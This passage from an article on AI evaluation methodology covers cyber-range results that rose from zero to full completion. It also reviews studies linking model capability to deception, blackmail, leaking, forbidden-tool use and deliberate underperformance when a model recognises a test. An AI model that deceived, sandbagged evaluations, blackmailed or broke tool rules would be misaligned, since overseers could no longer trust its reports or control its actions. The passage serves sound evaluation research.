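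According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on those models. A positive control can also mislead if the model under test recognises the evaluation and deliberately underperforms while the reference model does not. However many attempts a model fails, the zeros apply only to the prompts, tools and budget that the evaluator used.

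### From no completions to completion in every run

Cyber ranges are a recent example of tests on which scores of zero did not last long. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a 32-step range called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

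Until April 2026, no model had completed all 32 steps of the test, so a pass/fail score would have put every model at zero. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* then reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished in 3 of 10 attempts and had completed 22 steps on average across all attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model, had a pass rate of zero but completed 16 steps on average, half of the total.

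Step counts still separated models that never finished. In the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the institute warns that step counts don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. Researchers would need to test the two abilities separately to learn which one an attack requires.

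On another range, Cooling Tower, a zero may reflect a different ability from the one the range is described as testing. The range focuses on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April because it got stuck in the sections on ordinary IT systems, so the institute cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking operational technology.

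The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could easily be chance.

The most abrupt change came on Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards,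 and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended.

These completion counts don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol stalled near the start or near the end, so the evidence that partial progress came before full success is from The Last Ones. That pattern may not hold for a range without a planted route. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the institute's caution that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

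Scores on Zero Energy went straight from the floor to the ceiling. Completion counts no longer separate the two Astra models, but time and cost do. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The perfect scores are also uncertain, since 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent.

The institute's shorter cyber tasks also have a ceiling, so it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, although it allows up to 100 million on the ranges. Without the limit, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. The limit keeps models comparable, but the institute acknowledges that it understates what they can do.

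In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) describe mathematically how such tests can lag behind the models. They order tests by the level of danger each can detect. Their estimate of a model's danger is the highest level at which it succeeds, which is a lower bound. If tests detect danger at a constant rate r per unit of the scale, the chance that the estimate is more than d units too low is e^(−rd). With r = 2, the estimate is more than one unit too low about 14 percent of the time.

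Gaps in difficulty between tests can hide progress, just as gaps between items can. If a range is scored only by completion, a model that finishes some of the steps gets the same score as one that finishes none. Counting completed steps reveals some of that progress. For the same reason, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to test both at the level of ability they consider dangerous and within a margin of it, so that they can see when models are approaching that level.

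### Published correlations between capability and misbehaviour

Studies that compare general capability with misbehaviour have found positive, negative and near-zero relations. Most cover few models, and several have floor or ceiling effects.

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), models played a simple game in which a misleading message about their next move could help them win, and a control game in which it brought no benefit. The more a model's messages and actions diverged in the first game compared with the second, the better it tended to score on two reasoning tests (rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.53). The reported p-values of 0.017 and 0.030 imply about 17 models. With so few models, the 95 percent interval for the 0.57 correlation is roughly 0.12 to 0.82, so the relation could be anywhere from slight to very strong.

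*LH-Deception* (2025), by contrast, simulates long series of tasks and finds that models with longer interactions deceive more often (a correlation of 0.72). The paper links long interactions to weaker capability, because stronger models finish most tasks at the first attempt. But interaction length is an indirect measure of ability, and a longer interaction also gives a model more chances to deceive.

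The relation can also depend on which models a study includes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and compared the results with a combined score from MMLU and GPQA. Across 21 models, the rank correlation was −0.44, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. When they enlarged the set to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, which could easily be due to chance.

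Wang and colleagues also found no significant relation between three safety benchmarks and success at customer-service tasks after adjusting for knowledge. They do not conclude that safety and task ability are separate, because with so few models, a correlation had to be about 0.62 or more for them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. As they added models, the correlation between two of the safety benchmarks went from −0.64 among the first 7 to 0.02 among 18. A quarter of randomly chosen groups of seven models gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

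*DecepEval* (2026) measures deception in three kinds of task, both in neutral conditions and when the situation encourages it. More capable models generally deceived less in tool-use tasks and slightly more in coding tasks when encouraged to. In long tasks, deception rates often approached the 100 percent ceiling, which left little variation for capability to explain.

*DecepEval* also found that models from one developer tend to behave alike. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had similar deception rates despite different capability scores, while Claude models deceived more than GPT models of similar coding ability. Differences in training could therefore hide a relation between deception and capability or create a false one. For the same reason, twenty models from a few developers provide less information than twenty unrelated ones.

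Some tests are designed to require almost no ability. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an agent a task and two tools, a permitted one that always returns an error and a forbidden one that works. The forbidden tool takes no inputs, so almost any model that can call a tool can misuse it. The correlation between capability and safety was only about 0.10, and the paper describes the two as decoupled. This result is reasonable evidence about whether a model will break the rules when doing so is easy, but it provides little evidence about whether harmful acts outside the test require ability, because the forbidden tool does the difficult part for the model.

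*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) handles floors and unreliable scores more explicitly. It tests whether models can predict how their own behaviour will vary between test conditions. In nine combinations of a model and an evaluation, the model never misbehaved, so the paper omits the correlation instead of counting it as zero. Five of the nine combinations came from tests of blackmail, leaking and lethal actions, with 20 samples in each of 24 conditions.

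For any single condition, 0 out of 20 is consistent with a misbehaviour rate of up to 14 percent. If the rate were the same in all 24 conditions and the samples were independent, 0 out of 480 would lower that limit to 0.6 percent. The data are therefore good evidence that misbehaviour was rare on average, but weaker evidence that it was rare in each condition.

The paper also flags six combinations whose reliability fell below 0.5, a threshold set in advance. Even perfect predictions would be expected to correlate at only 0.50 to 0.70 with scores that noisy.

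### When a null result is evidence of independence

Attenuation can become an excuse for ignoring any unwelcome result. A researcher convinced that deception requires planning could blame every weak correlation on the tests. To prevent this, researchers can calculate in advance what correlation to expect from their tests if the suspected relation exists.

In the worked case, a true correlation of 0.70 should appear as about 0.24. An observed correlation of zero among 20 models has a 95 percent interval from −0.44 to 0.44, which includes 0.24, so it doesn't rule out a strong relation. Among 400 models, the interval would run from −0.10 to 0.10, which excludes 0.24. The researcher would then have to give up either the claim of a strong relation or the reliability estimates used in the calculation.

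An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning. The researcher first chooses the smallest correlation that would matter, then checks whether the data exclude correlations that large or larger. If the true correlation is zero and both quantities have graded, error-free scores, testing about 90 models gives an 80 percent chance of excluding correlations of 0.30 or more in either direction. With the tests in the worked case, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.11. Excluding it would take more than 700 models, so finding better tests is usually easier than finding enough models.

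Other results from the same models can show whether a test was too noisy to detect anything. The knowledge score that Wang and colleagues used correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks across 20 models, so noise in that score is unlikely to explain its weak correlation with blackmail and leaking in the larger set. But the test of misbehaviour could still be unreliable, and knowledge is not the same as planning, so the weak correlation doesn't show that planning is unnecessary.

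Zeros can also be strong evidence when the behaviour would be common if it existed. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts on which a model produces no harmful output. That result favours a harm rate of 0.5 percent over one of 1 percent by about 14 to 1. Even one harmful output would favour the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because the higher rate would produce about five on average. But zero harmful outputs would favour a rate of 0.05 percent over one of 0.1 percent by only 1.3 to 1.

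The most direct evidence that a behaviour doesn't require an ability is a model that shows the behaviour but clearly lacks the ability. One confirmed case is enough, however strongly the two correlate across other models. To confirm that a model deceives but can't plan, for example, an evaluator would need a planning test that capable models nearly always pass, several attempts with different prompts, and a check that the model wasn't failing on purpose. The evaluator would also need to rule out honest mistakes, since a model that misremembers a fact can look as if it is lying.

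Researchers can also vary the ability within a single model, which avoids differences between developers. Suppose limiting a model's reasoning lowers its planning score from 80 to 30 percent, while its deception rate stays at 40 percent in 400 scenarios under each condition. The margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely. The remaining planning ability might be enough for simple lies, so researchers would have to lower it further, or use scenarios that need longer plans, before concluding that deception doesn't require planning.
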